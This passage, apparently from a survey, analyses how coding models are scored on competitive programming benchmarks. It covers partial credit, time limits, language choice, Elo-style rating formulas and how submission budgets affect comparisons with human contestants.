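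The clearest comparison of pass/fail grading and partial credit on the same runs comes from a software engineering benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which graded coding agents on changes to large programs. Under pass/fail grading, four of the models would have scored between 1.0% and 3.8%. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. Partial credit can be too generous, so the benchmark caps the score, for example at 60%, of any change that lacks an essential property.

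In IOI scoring, a single failed test loses the whole subtask, which makes it harder for a weak program to earn points. A benchmark that scored programs by the share of tests passed would be easier to exploit. If 40 of 50 pair-counting tests used short lists, the program that tries every pair would score 80%.

Subtasks also change how researchers run the models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sampled 10,000 programs from OpenAI's o1-ioi for each subtask. The later o3 needed only 1,000 per whole problem and passed the gold threshold for IOI 2024 with 50 submissions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) returned to separate subtasks, rewriting each as its own problem.

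The rules for combining submissions also affect scores. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared a model's single submission, made without feedback, with the scores of IOI contestants, who keep their best result on each subtask across all their submissions. The paper acknowledges that this puts the model at a disadvantage.

A model can also learn more from subtask scores than from a bare rejection. Ficek and colleagues use this in GenCorrect, which runs five rounds per problem. In each round, the model writes 200 programs and the system submits ten of them. The system then shows the model how many points each submission earned on every subtask and prompts it to pick one subtask that still has points to gain. Over the five rounds, their larger model's score on IOI 2025 rose from 343.9 to 502.0 points. On the 12 problems of the ICPC 2025 World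 Finals, where the judge only accepts or rejects programs, the same model went from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving.

Ficek and colleagues suggest that ICPC's feedback contains too little information for further progress. This is consistent with the results, since the model gained 62% of the points it was missing at IOI and only 20% of the problems it was missing at ICPC. But the problems were different too, and the last few at a World Finals may be too hard for the model. Some of the IOI gain also didn't require feedback. When the same model wrote 200 independent programs per problem and kept the best result on each subtask, it averaged 505 points. GenCorrect matched that score with 50 submissions instead of 200, though it wrote 1,000 programs to do so. A run with 50 submissions and no feedback would show how much the subtask scores contributed.

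### What verdict counts show and hide

The June 2026 study breaks down the failures of two models by verdict. Each model had to write a plan and a proof before its Python program, and had one attempt per problem.

| Verdict | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 116 | 200 |
| Wrong answer | 183 | 80 |
| Compile error | 6 | 31 |
| Runtime error | 10 | 3 |
| Time limit exceeded | 0 | 1 |

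Wrong answers made up 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude's. These counts are far from enough to support the study's conclusion that the models write valid, fast enough code and that their weakness is algorithmic reasoning.

The study ran each program on at most three public tests, with five seconds for each. Public tests are often as small as the pair-counting sample, which even the slowest program finishes instantly. According to the study, these light tests are part of the reason it recorded only one exceeded time limit. Deng and colleagues found that even the full official tests at USACO can miss slow programs.

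The study may have marked some correct answers as wrong. Many Codeforces problems have several valid answers, but the study accepted only the exact expected output and describes no checker.

Claude's compile errors probably have little to do with its knowledge of Python. It had nine compile errors when asked for code alone and 31 when it had to write a proof first. The study limited each response to 2,048 tokens and reports that some of Claude's were cut off, and half a program is usually not valid Python. If Claude had solved those 31 problems as often as the others, its pass rate would have been about 70% instead of 63.5%, though that estimate is too high if hard problems tend to get longer responses. The results don't show what current reasoning models get wrong, because the token limit rules out the long chains of thought they depend on and both models tested were behind the best of 2026.

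Full tests and a checker don't show whether a wrong answer came from a bad idea or a coding mistake. *Idea First, Code Later* separates the two by having models write a plan before the program. An experienced medallist judged 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for 11 problems. In this small sample, none of the 15 correct plans led to a wrong answer. Twelve led to accepted programs, two to programs that were too slow and one to a crash. None of the seven incorrect plans led to an accepted program.

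A wrong-answer verdict doesn't always mean that the model's plan was wrong. When the same study gave models expert-written plans for all 83 of its problems, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 67.5% to 83.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 16.9% to 48.2%. Even with correct plans, wrong answers were still among the most common remaining failures. Some of these may come from misunderstanding the plan rather than from coding mistakes, because expert plans are short and assume familiarity with standard techniques. Reading the failed programs, as the medallists working with Zheng and colleagues did, gives a better diagnosis than the verdict.

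Shares of failures can also mislead because they must add up to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning each exceeded the query budget in about 5% of all the programs they wrote. But Gemini fails much less often, so these programs make up 11.9% of its failures, compared with 6.3% of DeepSeek's. Li and colleagues' point that exceeded query budgets are more prevalent among the strongest models is therefore true of these two models as a share of failures, but not as a share of all programs.

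The same thing happens when GPT-5.2 revises its programs over five rounds. Between the first round and the fifth, the number of unsolved problems fell from 151 to 104. Problems ending in a wrong answer fell from about 92 to 65, although their share of the unsolved problems rose slightly, from 61% to 63%. Broken protocols fell proportionally more, from about 21 to 4, which fits Li and colleagues' view that feedback mainly repairs failures of execution. Still, the drop in wrong answers accounted for more than half of the improvement.

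A "time limit exceeded" verdict hides the most about a program's other bugs, because the judge stops the program before there is an answer to check. If a program that tries every pair also stores its total in a 32-bit variable, the overflow shows up only after someone makes the program faster. Newer models seem to exceed the time limit less often. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rarely ran out of time, while two older Gemma 3 models ran out of time on 60% to 70% of the tests they failed on problems with known efficient methods.

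## Time limits, memory limits and programming languages

With unlimited time, trying every pair would solve the pair-counting problem. Because of the two-second limit, a contestant also has to find an efficient method, which is often the hard part. The limits therefore determine much of what a contest benchmark measures, but they are difficult to reproduce on another machine or in another programming language.

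### What the limits rule out

A full-size list has 200,000 numbers and 19,999,900,000 pairs. A common rule of thumb allows 100 million simple operations per second, so trying every pair would take about 200 seconds. *Solvita* (2026), a system that solves contest problems with language models, includes this rule in one of its prompts to check whether a proposed method is fast enough. The rule is cautious. A fast processor might manage a billion simple operations per second, but trying every pair would still take 20 seconds, ten times the limit.

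The faster method sorts the list and puts one marker on the smallest number and another on the largest. If the two marked numbers add up to at most K, the smaller one also forms a valid pair with every number between them, so the program counts all these pairs at once and moves the lower marker up. If the sum is above K, the larger number is too big to pair with any remaining number, so the program moves the upper marker down. On the sample list 1, 3, 4 with K = 5, the first sum is 1 + 4 = 5, so the program counts two pairs and moves the lower marker to 3. The next sum, 3 + 4 = 7, is too large, so the program moves the upper marker down to 3. The markers have now met, and the answer is 2.

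Each step moves one marker, so the sweep takes fewer than 200,000 steps. Sorting takes about n log₂ n steps, or 3.5 million. The whole program needs under 4 million steps, or about 0.04 seconds by the rule of thumb.

The 256 MB memory limit similarly rules out storing every pair sum. Each sum is at most 2 billion and fits in 4 bytes, so storing them all would take 80 GB, or 160 GB with 8-byte variables. The list itself needs only 0.8 MB. The limit also rules out building a table that shows how many numbers in the list are no larger than each possible value, which a program could use to look up the number of partners for each integer. This table would take only 4 MB if the integers went up to 1,000,000, but it takes 4 GB with values up to 1,000,000,000.

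A program has to stay within the limits on the worst legal input, so a method that looks fast can still fail. Deng and colleagues found inputs that make some officially accepted USACO programs fail. One of these programs solves its main problem efficiently, but then runs an extra loop whose length is the square of the number of identical entries. When all 200,000 entries are identical, the loop takes 40 billion steps.

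### Choosing a limit

Contestants can also use the constraints to work out what kind of method they need. The table uses the rule of thumb to estimate the largest input each kind of method can handle in two seconds.

| Steps for n items | Example | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | Trying every subset | 27 |
| n³ | Three nested loops over a list | About 580 |
| n² | Comparing each number with every other | About 14,000 |
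| n log₂ n | Sorting | About 8.7 million |
| n | Reading a list once | 200 million |

With n up to 200,000, a contestant can rule out methods that take n² steps and look for one closer to n log n.

A problem setter wants a time limit well above the running time of the intended solution and well below that of a slow one. For pair counting, these times are roughly 0.04 seconds and 20 seconds or more, so a two-second limit leaves plenty of room on both sides, and a clumsy implementation of the efficient algorithm still passes.

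In other problems, the running times of the intended method and a slower one are closer together. A method that takes n√n steps needs about 89 million steps for 200,000 numbers, or 0.9 seconds, so it would pass. Lowering the time limit could reject it, but would risk rejecting inefficient versions of the intended method too. Raising n to 1,000,000 works better, because the n√n method then takes 10 seconds, while sorting, the intended method, takes only 0.2 seconds.

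Benchmark builders who set their own limits have to make the same choice. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, allows three times as long as its slowest reference solution takes on that solution's longest test, mainly to stop infinite loops and extremely slow programs. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) allows only 0.1 seconds more than the reference program's average time on its slowest test. If the reference takes 1 second, the first rule gives a limit of 3 seconds and the second gives 1.1 seconds, so a program that uses the intended method but takes twice as long passes only under the first.

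The tight limit suits a study of whether models can reinvent a particular algorithm. On the task of finding the majority item in a list, it ruled out programs that counted items in a lookup table, even though they also run in linear time. A limit this tight would reject many good solutions in a contest benchmark.

Moderate changes to a limit often make little difference. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* scored models on NP-complete problems under four time limits and told them the limit in advance. Raising it from one second to ten lifted the average pass@1 only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and only one pair of models changed places in the ranking. This is partly because a method with 2ⁿ steps can handle only about three more items when given ten times as long. A longer limit also makes little difference for pair counting, because by the rule of thumb a program that tries every pair can handle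 about 20,000 numbers in two seconds and 63,000 in twenty, both far below 200,000.

The paper infers from the small gain that most failures came from wrong or crashing programs. But the gain shows only that few programs were slightly too slow, because a program that needs 20 seconds fails under all four limits.

Some programs that time out would still fail if they had more time. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reran programs that had timed out, giving them 100 times as long, and between 5% and 14% of them ran out of memory, a problem that their original verdicts had not shown.

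### Running the tests on another machine

A contest sets its time limits for its own machines. A program that takes 1.5 seconds there takes 2.25 seconds on a processor two thirds as fast, so under a two-second limit its verdict changes from accepted to time limit exceeded. On a much faster processor, a method too slow for the contest can pass.

Other work on the same machine can also make a program take longer, for reasons unrelated to its code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in training, where a system runs a model's programs to decide which to reward. The machines that run them also handle other jobs, such as logging and coordinating the training run. Stopping a program on schedule also depends on another process responding in time. The effect is largest for very short runs, where a small delay can be a large part of the total time.

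One remedy is to measure processor time, which counts only the time the processor spends on the program. If four programs take turns on one processor core and each needs one second of work, they finish after about four seconds, but each has used only one second of processor time. Li and colleagues measure processor time in InteractBench to match contest judging. They also cap elapsed time, because a program that waits forever for the judge's reply uses almost no processor time. Measuring processor time doesn't remove all interference, because programs that run side by side share the machine's memory system, which can increase the processor time each one needs.

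The compiler and its settings also affect whether a program meets the time limit. Li and colleagues specify GCC 11.4 with the C++17 standard and the optimisation setting "O2". Some other settings let a program process eight numbers with one instruction. If this made the pair-counting loop eight times as fast, trying every pair would take 2.5 seconds instead of 20, and the program would meet the time limit on a slightly faster machine. Some compilers could also replace the extra loop in the USACO program with a formula, because the loop only adds up consecutive numbers.

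Some benchmarks apply the same time limit to every problem, whatever limit the original contest set. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* allows five seconds per test and treats a longer run as a sign of an inefficient method. This is looser than a contest limit of one second but stricter than a limit of ten.

### The original judge or a recalibrated limit

Submitting programs to the original judge avoids these differences, which is one reason Quan and colleagues did so for CodeElo. *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used the live Codeforces judge to test a system that repairs its programs after each failed verdict. Others can inspect the released programs and archived verdicts, but repeating the experiment is harder because 167 of the 367 problems come from ICPC World Finals, and rerunning those requires a logged-in Codeforces account with a high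 rating.

Alternatively, benchmark builders can recalibrate the limits locally using programs with known verdicts. Suppose the accepted programs for a problem take up to 2.6 seconds on the benchmark's machine, and the fastest program that the contest rejected as too slow takes 6 seconds. Any limit between the two reproduces all these verdicts. No single limit can do so if an accepted program runs longer than one rejected as too slow. Scaling the limit by the running time of one reference program is less reliable, because a new machine may speed up some kinds of program more than others.

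Calibration also requires consistent conditions. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* judges programs on a separate machine and never runs more of them at once than the machine has processor cores. To set each threshold, it runs eight copies of the reference program at once and averages the results, so the threshold allows for some of the load that the models' programs will face.

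The report on Step 3.5 Flash, a language model released in 2026, describes a similar check of a local judge for 53 Codeforces problems. The judge passed all the accepted human programs tested and rejected 92.45% of the failed ones. About one failed program in 13 got through, but the figure doesn't show whether loose limits or weak tests were the cause.

Li and colleagues combined the two approaches by judging programs locally, then submitting a sample to the official judges by hand where the sites allowed it. This is a sensible compromise for most benchmarks, because small differences between machines rarely matter when the fast and slow methods for a problem have very different running times. A sample can reveal the problems where machine differences do matter.

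### C++ and Python

The same algorithm can run at very different speeds in different languages. The judge compiles a C++ program before running it, while the standard version of Python interprets the program, so simple loops often take tens of times as long in Python. Pair counting is still easy in Python because the sweep is short and the built-in sort is compiled code. But if an intended solution needs 100 million loop steps and Python takes 30 times as long per step, a program that runs for about one second in C++ takes about 30 seconds in Python.

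Human contestants mostly avoid the problem by using C++. Quan and colleagues found that 201 of 250 random Codeforces submissions were in C++. Nearly all the models they tested chose Python more than 95% of the time when the prompt didn't specify a language. When they made several models use each language in turn, every model got a higher rating in C++.

The results on OJBench, also from 2025, are more mixed. The table gives pass@1 in percent for six of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

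| Model | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.3 | 46.1 |
| o3-mini | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.9 | 1.0 |

Of the 20 reasoning models Wang and colleagues tested, 9 scored higher in C++ and 11 in Python, so the results don't support their conclusion that most reasoning models do better in C++. Some of these differences are tiny. The advantage of C++ is clearer among the strongest models, and o4-mini's gain of nearly 13 points is too large to be chance.

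They attribute the gains to C++'s speed. This is plausible, since exceeding the time limit was the most common failure in their repair experiment. Models had trouble fixing these failures even after seeing the verdict, because the fix usually requires a better algorithm, while compile errors fell much more.

The last two rows of the table show smaller models trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, and language speed can't explain their results. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training data made the models much better at Python than at C++. A comparison between languages therefore reflects both the speed of each language and the model's skill in it.

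Giving Python programs extra time should reduce the effect of their slower speed. The Step 3.5 Flash developers doubled the time limit for Python and Java on their 53 problems. They used the standard Python interpreter instead of PyPy, a faster version that compiles parts of a program while it runs, because PyPy's warm-up time is inconsistent. All eight models they tested still scored higher in C++ than in Python, by 8.4 points on average. Step 3.5 Flash scored 86.1% in C++ and 81.5% in Python. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 81.6% in C++, 80.7% in Java and 66.5% in Python.

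The remaining gap could mean that doubling the limit isn't enough or that the models write worse Python. If Python takes 30 times as long per step, a doubled limit still allows it only a fifteenth as many steps as C++.

### Twelve languages under one limit

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on LiveCodeBench problems in 12 languages. Every program could use up to 6 seconds of elapsed time per test and 4 GB of memory, whatever its language. The table gives pass@1 in percent for four of the models in five of the languages, averaged over ten runs on the problems from February to May 2025.

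| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

Python had the highest average across the 24 models, at 48.2%, compared with about 44% for C++ and Java, even though Python programs usually run more slowly. Rust programs usually run about as fast as C++, so Nemotron's drop from 64.4% in Python to 2.8% in Rust must be mostly due to its skill in the language rather than speed. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that models have seen much more Python in training, and they found more compile errors in languages such as Rust and C++.

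The five models with the highest averages all scored 1.2 to 2.1 points higher in C++ than in Python. These gains are far smaller than o4-mini's on OJBench, probably because LiveCodeBench's easier problems and the six-second limit let more slow programs pass.

The choice of language can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 leads GPT-OSS-120B by 2.9 points in Python but trails it by 3.8 points on average across all 12 languages.

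Some of the differences may come from the test machines rather than the models. Ivanova and colleagues report noticeably more timeouts in Java, Rust and Go and suggest that models sometimes write inefficient programs. The extra timeouts are odd for Rust and Go, which usually run much faster than Python. The limit was on elapsed time and the tests ran on 90 processors in parallel, so machine load may have contributed.

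The software versions are uncertain too. The paper's main text lists GCC 13 and Java 21, while its appendix lists GCC 14.3 and Java 8. The appendix also lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. Programs that use newer features wouldn't compile with it, which may partly explain why Scala had the lowest average of the 12 languages.

Ivanova and colleagues also compared their Python scores with 17 published ones. They found an average difference of about 3 points, which they attributed to natural variation. But 16 of their 17 scores were lower than the originals, which looks more like an effect of the set-up. The cause may be their low sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, rather than the machine. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.6 increased Qwen3-8B's Python score from 46.3% to 50.5%. The ranking also shifted slightly, with Qwen3-235B-A22B moving from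 seventh to fifth among the eight models compared on the newest problems.

### One limit or a limit for each language

Using one limit for all languages follows the usual contest rule and makes the choice of language part of the task. This is fair if the model is free to choose. A contestant whose Python program is too slow can rewrite it in C++, but a model can't if the benchmark accepts only Python, and this handicap can lower its score.

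Separate limits for each language, as in *PROBE*, are better for testing whether a model found an efficient algorithm in whatever language it used. But a slow language isn't equally slow at every operation. Suppose a benchmark gives Python 30 times the two-second limit for pair counting, or 60 seconds. A Python program can use NumPy, a library of compiled routines for working with lists of numbers, to compare one number with all the others in a single call. If NumPy does a billion comparisons per second, trying every pair takes about 20 seconds, so the extra time meant for ordinary Python loops also allows the inefficient method that the limit was supposed to reject.

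Benchmark builders who scale their limits should run known slow methods in every language, including versions that use fast libraries. The original limits and a free choice of language are better for comparisons with human contestants. A benchmark can also rerun only the programs that timed out, with a longer limit, and publish both scores. This takes little extra computation and shows how many points depend on the limit.

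## Scoring a model on the same scale as human contestants

Contest problems can help show whether a model would beat a good student, because people have already attempted them under known rules and their results are public. A pass rate alone, such as 40%, doesn't show this. Researchers use the human results to place models on three scales. An Elo rating measures a contestant's skill, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will do better. A percentile is the share of human contestants who do worse than the model. A medal threshold is the lowest score that earned a particular medal in one contest.

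### Ratings, percentiles and medals

In *Open Codeforces Rating System*, Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov (2015) explains that a contestant rated 200 points above another should finish ahead about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should do so about 90% of the time. In theory these odds hold in any contest, so ratings can be used to compare people who have never competed against each other.

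A model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave GPT-4o a Codeforces rating of 808 and put it at the 11th percentile. In LiveCodeBench Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning had almost the same rating, 804, but Zheng and colleagues placed it in the top 70.7%, which is the 29th percentile. The percentiles may differ because OpenAI used Codeforces' leaderboard of active participants, while Zheng and colleagues refer to all human contestants.

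In LiveOIBench, Zou and colleagues compare models with contestants from 14 informatics olympiads. GPT-5, released in 2025, reached the 81.76th percentile and GPT-OSS-120B the 60th. Many olympiad contestants had to qualify, so the 82nd percentile is probably harder to reach among them than on Codeforces. At IOI, the top twelfth of contestants get gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze. If every olympiad used those shares, the 81.76th percentile would earn silver and the 60th bronze. But a single percentile for 72 contests can hide large differences between a junior olympiad and IOI.

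Medal thresholds are easy to understand, but they change from year to year because they depend on how the contestants perform. The gold threshold at the IOI was about 360 points out of 600 in 2024, 438.3 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026. A score of 400 would have earned gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. A medal also doesn't show how far a score was above the threshold, since 362 points and a perfect 600 would both have earned gold in 2024.

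### From a place in a contest to a rating

For CodeElo, Quan and colleagues calculate a model's rating from its place among the people who took part in the same contest. Suppose the model has an unknown rating r and human contestant i has rating rᵢ. On the Elo curve, the probability that this person finishes ahead of the model is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r-r_i)/400}}.$$

Adding these probabilities for all n people gives the expected number who finish ahead of the model. The printed formula sets this sum equal to the model's place, m:

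$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r-r_i)/400}}.$$

A higher r makes every term smaller, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range of possible ratings.

But the formula seems to be off by one place. A model that finishes behind one person is second, so its expected place is the sum of the humans' chances of beating it, plus 1. Suppose the humans have ratings of 1400, 1800 and 2200 and the model comes second. The printed formula sets the sum to 2, which gives the model a rating of about 1587. With the extra 1, the sum is 1 and the rating is about 2013. At that rating, the three humans have chances of about 3%, 23% and 75% of beating the model, which add up to about 1, the number of people who finished ahead of it.

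| Model's place among three humans | Rating from the printed formula | Rating with 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2013 | Infinitely high |
| 2nd | 1587 | 2013 |
| 3rd | Infinitely low | 1587 |
| 4th | No solution | Infinitely low |

The bottom row shows that the printed formula can't be right. For a model that comes last, three probabilities would have to add up to 4, which is impossible, so the formula has no solution.

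In Codeforces' published method, MikeMirzayanov describes the expected place as the sum "plus one", because places start from 1. The post's edit history shows that the formula also lacked the 1 originally and that he added it on 1 November 2015.

A paper with a misprinted formula may still report correct ratings, because its code may differ from the printed formula. inclusionAI publishes a rating calculator with AReaL, its system for training language models, and the calculator's documentation cites CodeElo as a reference for the method. This calculator adds the 1 but counts the model's place from 0, so first place is 0. It therefore errs in the opposite direction and rates the model as if it had finished one place higher. In the example with three humans, a model in third place would get 2013, the rating for second place.

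A one-place difference in rank matters little in the middle of a large contest but more near the top. If 1,000 humans all had a rating of 1500, a model in 500th place would get about 1500 from the printed formula and 1501 from the corrected one. A model in second place would get about 2579 from the printed formula and 2700 from the corrected one.

### Why the scale fails at the top

The corrected formula gives no finite rating for a first place. The sum would have to be 0, but it is always above 0 because the formula gives every human some chance of beating the model, however high the model's rating is. A first place shows that the model did better than everyone else that day, but not by how much.

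Human winners on Codeforces still get finite ratings because the site uses their previous ratings as well as their latest result. It takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that matches this mean, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. Suppose a person with a rating of 1600 comes second against the same three humans. The expected place was 2.97, and the geometric mean of 2.97 and 2 is 2.44, which corresponds to a rating of about 1826. The new rating is therefore about 1713, before a small correction that Codeforces applies against inflation. Before one round in 2015, the contestant tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. A win would have given a mean of √1.7, or about 1.3, which still corresponds to a finite rating.

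Researchers who rate a model on each contest separately have to cap its rating. For example, inclusionAI's calculator never searches higher than 100 points above the best human in the contest, so the rating of a model that wins easily depends on who else entered.

A ceiling of this kind may have affected *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much these ratings vary. It rated five models on eight Codeforces contests, two from each division. In Division 4, the easiest, which is for people rated up to about 1400, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged exactly 1500.5, most likely because both reached the maximum. A contest for beginners can't show how strong a good model is, yet the study treats such low ratings in this division as a sign that problem difficulty affects the models.

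DeepSeek V3.1 had the study's largest difference between divisions, 1,122 points, with averages of 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. A ceiling near 1500 would explain only about half of that difference. Some of the rest could be chance, since each average covers only two contests.

Ratings also become very sensitive to rank near the top. In the example with 1,000 equal humans, falling from second to third place lowers the model's rating by 120 points. This may be why the report on Step 3.5 Flash notes that models' ratings in Division 2 contests have become outliers, since the strongest human contestants mostly compete in Division 1.

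### Rating a model by the problems it solves

Zheng and colleagues avoid contest places in LiveCodeBench Pro and use the difficulty ratings of the problems. The Elo curve that predicts whether a person with rating r will solve a problem also gives the model's chance, pᵢ, of solving problem i. They choose the r that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{solved}} \ln p_i \;+ \sum_{\text{unsolved}} \ln(1-p_i) \;-\; \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

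The two sums measure how well r fits the results. The last term is a Bayesian prior, an assumption, made before seeing the results, that the rating is probably within about σ of μ.

Without the prior, the best r makes the expected number of solved problems equal the actual number. A model that solves two of three problems rated 1400, 1800 and 2200 would again get about 2013. If it solves all three, the fit keeps improving as r rises, so no finite r is best. Adding the prior makes the rating finite, but the choice of prior then largely determines it. With μ = 1500, the model gets about 2244 if σ = 500 and about 2497 if σ = 1000.

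This method improves on a pass rate by accounting for difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the "two pointers" problems, which use the same technique as the fast pair-counting program, but only 37% of the problems that needed a segment tree. The segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777. The model's rating was therefore higher on the segment-tree problems, at 2495 compared with 1923 on the two-pointers problems.

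The contestants' skill level also doesn't cap a model's rating. On Division 4 problems, o4-mini-high got 2052, far above the ratings of the people those contests are for. But the rating still depends on which contests are used. DeepSeek-R1 got 1502 on Division 4 problems and only 1055 in contests that combine Divisions 1 and 2.

Zheng and colleagues call the method speed-neutral because it ignores how long the model took. The method is only partly speed-neutral, because the difficulty ratings come from people working under a time limit. If many contestants run out of time before reaching a problem, it gets a higher difficulty rating, and a model without that time pressure gets more credit for solving it.

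### OpenAI's simulated contests

OpenAI's paper instead recreated 12 whole Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, with the full hidden tests and up to ten submissions per problem. It calculated each model's place in every contest, then chose the rating that made those places most likely. GPT-4o was rated 808, o1-preview 1258 (62nd percentile) and o1 1673 (89th percentile). An early version of o3 later reached 2724 (99.8th percentile). These ratings are now out of date, but they show how quickly reasoning models overtook most human contestants.

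Codeforces rewards speed, and a model can work on every problem at once. To adjust for this, OpenAI gave o3, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. This gave o3 a lower rating than its actual speed would have. o3 still had a smaller advantage because its submissions ran against the full tests immediately, whereas people see only the pretest results during a contest.

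GPT-4o's rating was 808 in OpenAI's simulation and 592 in LiveCodeBench Pro. Different problems and possibly different versions of the model may account for some of the gap, but OpenAI also allowed ten submissions per problem, while the main results in LiveCodeBench Pro are based on one.

### Reruns, submission order and the choice of contests

A model's rating can change a lot between runs on the same contests. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran each model three times on their eight contests. MiniMax-M2 had average ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 in its three runs, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points.

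The order of submissions also affects a model's score. Suppose a model writes nine programs for a 1,000-point Codeforces problem and only one is correct. If it submits the correct program first, it loses no points for failed attempts, but if it submits that program last, it loses 50 points for each of the eight failures and gets at most 600. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared the best and worst possible orders and found a difference of up to 394 rating points in one contest, which was an extreme case. For DeepSeek V3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

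Their main example of conflicting ratings is DeepSeek-R1, which was rated 2029 in its first report and 1530 in a later one. A different choice of contests could alone explain the gap of nearly 500 points. Without details of the contests, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, a difference of 100 or 200 points between two published ratings is weak evidence of which model is better.

### How the submission budget changes the result

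A model's medal can depend on how many programs it may write and submit. In the IOI 2025 experiment by Ficek and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 304 points with one program per problem, below the gold threshold of 438.3. It scored 502 with the five rounds of GenCorrect described earlier, within IOI's limit of 50 submissions. The table also includes Nano-CC, a much smaller model.

| Programs written per problem | Submissions per problem | Ultra-CC | Nano-CC |
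|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 304 | 291 |
| 200 (one round) | 10 | 343.9 | 360.6 |
| 1,000 (five rounds) | 50 | 502.0 | 468.2 |
| 200, without feedback | 200 | 505 | 461 |

Ultra-CC passed the gold threshold in the third round, after writing 600 programs and submitting 30 for each problem. The result in the bottom row wouldn't count at IOI, because it used four times the permitted number of submissions. None of the ten models in the paper's one-program comparison reached gold. The best, GLM 5.2, scored 66% of the points, or about 396.

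Scoring a model on a single program may underrate it in a comparison with people, who can test their programs before submitting them and, under IOI's rules, can submit 50 times. A fair comparison under those rules therefore gives the model 50 submissions too. It is harder to decide how many programs the model may write before choosing those 50.

OpenAI's results from IOI 2024 show how much the submission limit affects a model's score. Its o1-ioi system scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, selected from thousands of programs. That put it at the 49th percentile, just short of a medal. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The system had generated programs good enough for gold, but its selection method didn't include enough of them in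 the 50 submissions.

The same happens on Codeforces. The basic o1-ioi model had a rating of 1807. Without any change to the model, rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214.

### Conditions that differ between people and models

Contest rules assume that the contestants are people, so they leave many differences unregulated. The table lists the main ones.

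| Condition | Human contestant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Needs minutes to type a long program | Writes quickly, and some ratings ignore its time altogether |
| Parallel work | Works on one idea at a time | Can write hundreds of programs at once |
| Running code | Can compile and test before submitting | Depends on the harness |
| Wrong submissions | Cost points or time in most contests | Cost nothing under pass@k |
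| Cost | One person's time and a computer | From a few cents to a large cluster of processors |

Zheng and colleagues estimate that treating a model as infinitely fast adds 200 to 300 points to its rating. The inclusionAI calculator treats models this way, deducting points for failed attempts but not for time. It would give a model 450 points for the solution that earned 390 in the earlier Codeforces scoring example.

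When a model writes many programs in parallel for each problem, its rating measures the model together with the method that selects which programs to submit. On one problem with a difficulty rating of 2300, only 6 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would include a correct one about 5% of the time. But o3's system ranked the programs with a learned scoring function, and the first one it submitted was correct.

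A model can be at a disadvantage if it cannot run code, because people can compile a program and try the sample before they submit. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high made an unusually high number of compilation errors without these tools. They also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating, and 45 more of o3-mini's failed on the problem's own sample. With tools, a model can also write a slow but reliable program and use it to check a fast one, as contestants do.

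Zheng and colleagues tried to estimate how much tools add to a model's rating. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. In LiveCodeBench Pro, without tools, o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting got 1793 with one attempt and 2334 with ten. They attribute most of the remaining gap of almost 400 points to tools, but some of it could come from the reasoning setting. With one attempt, the high setting got 2116, which was 323 points more than medium. Different contests or a different treatment of speed could also contribute to the gap.

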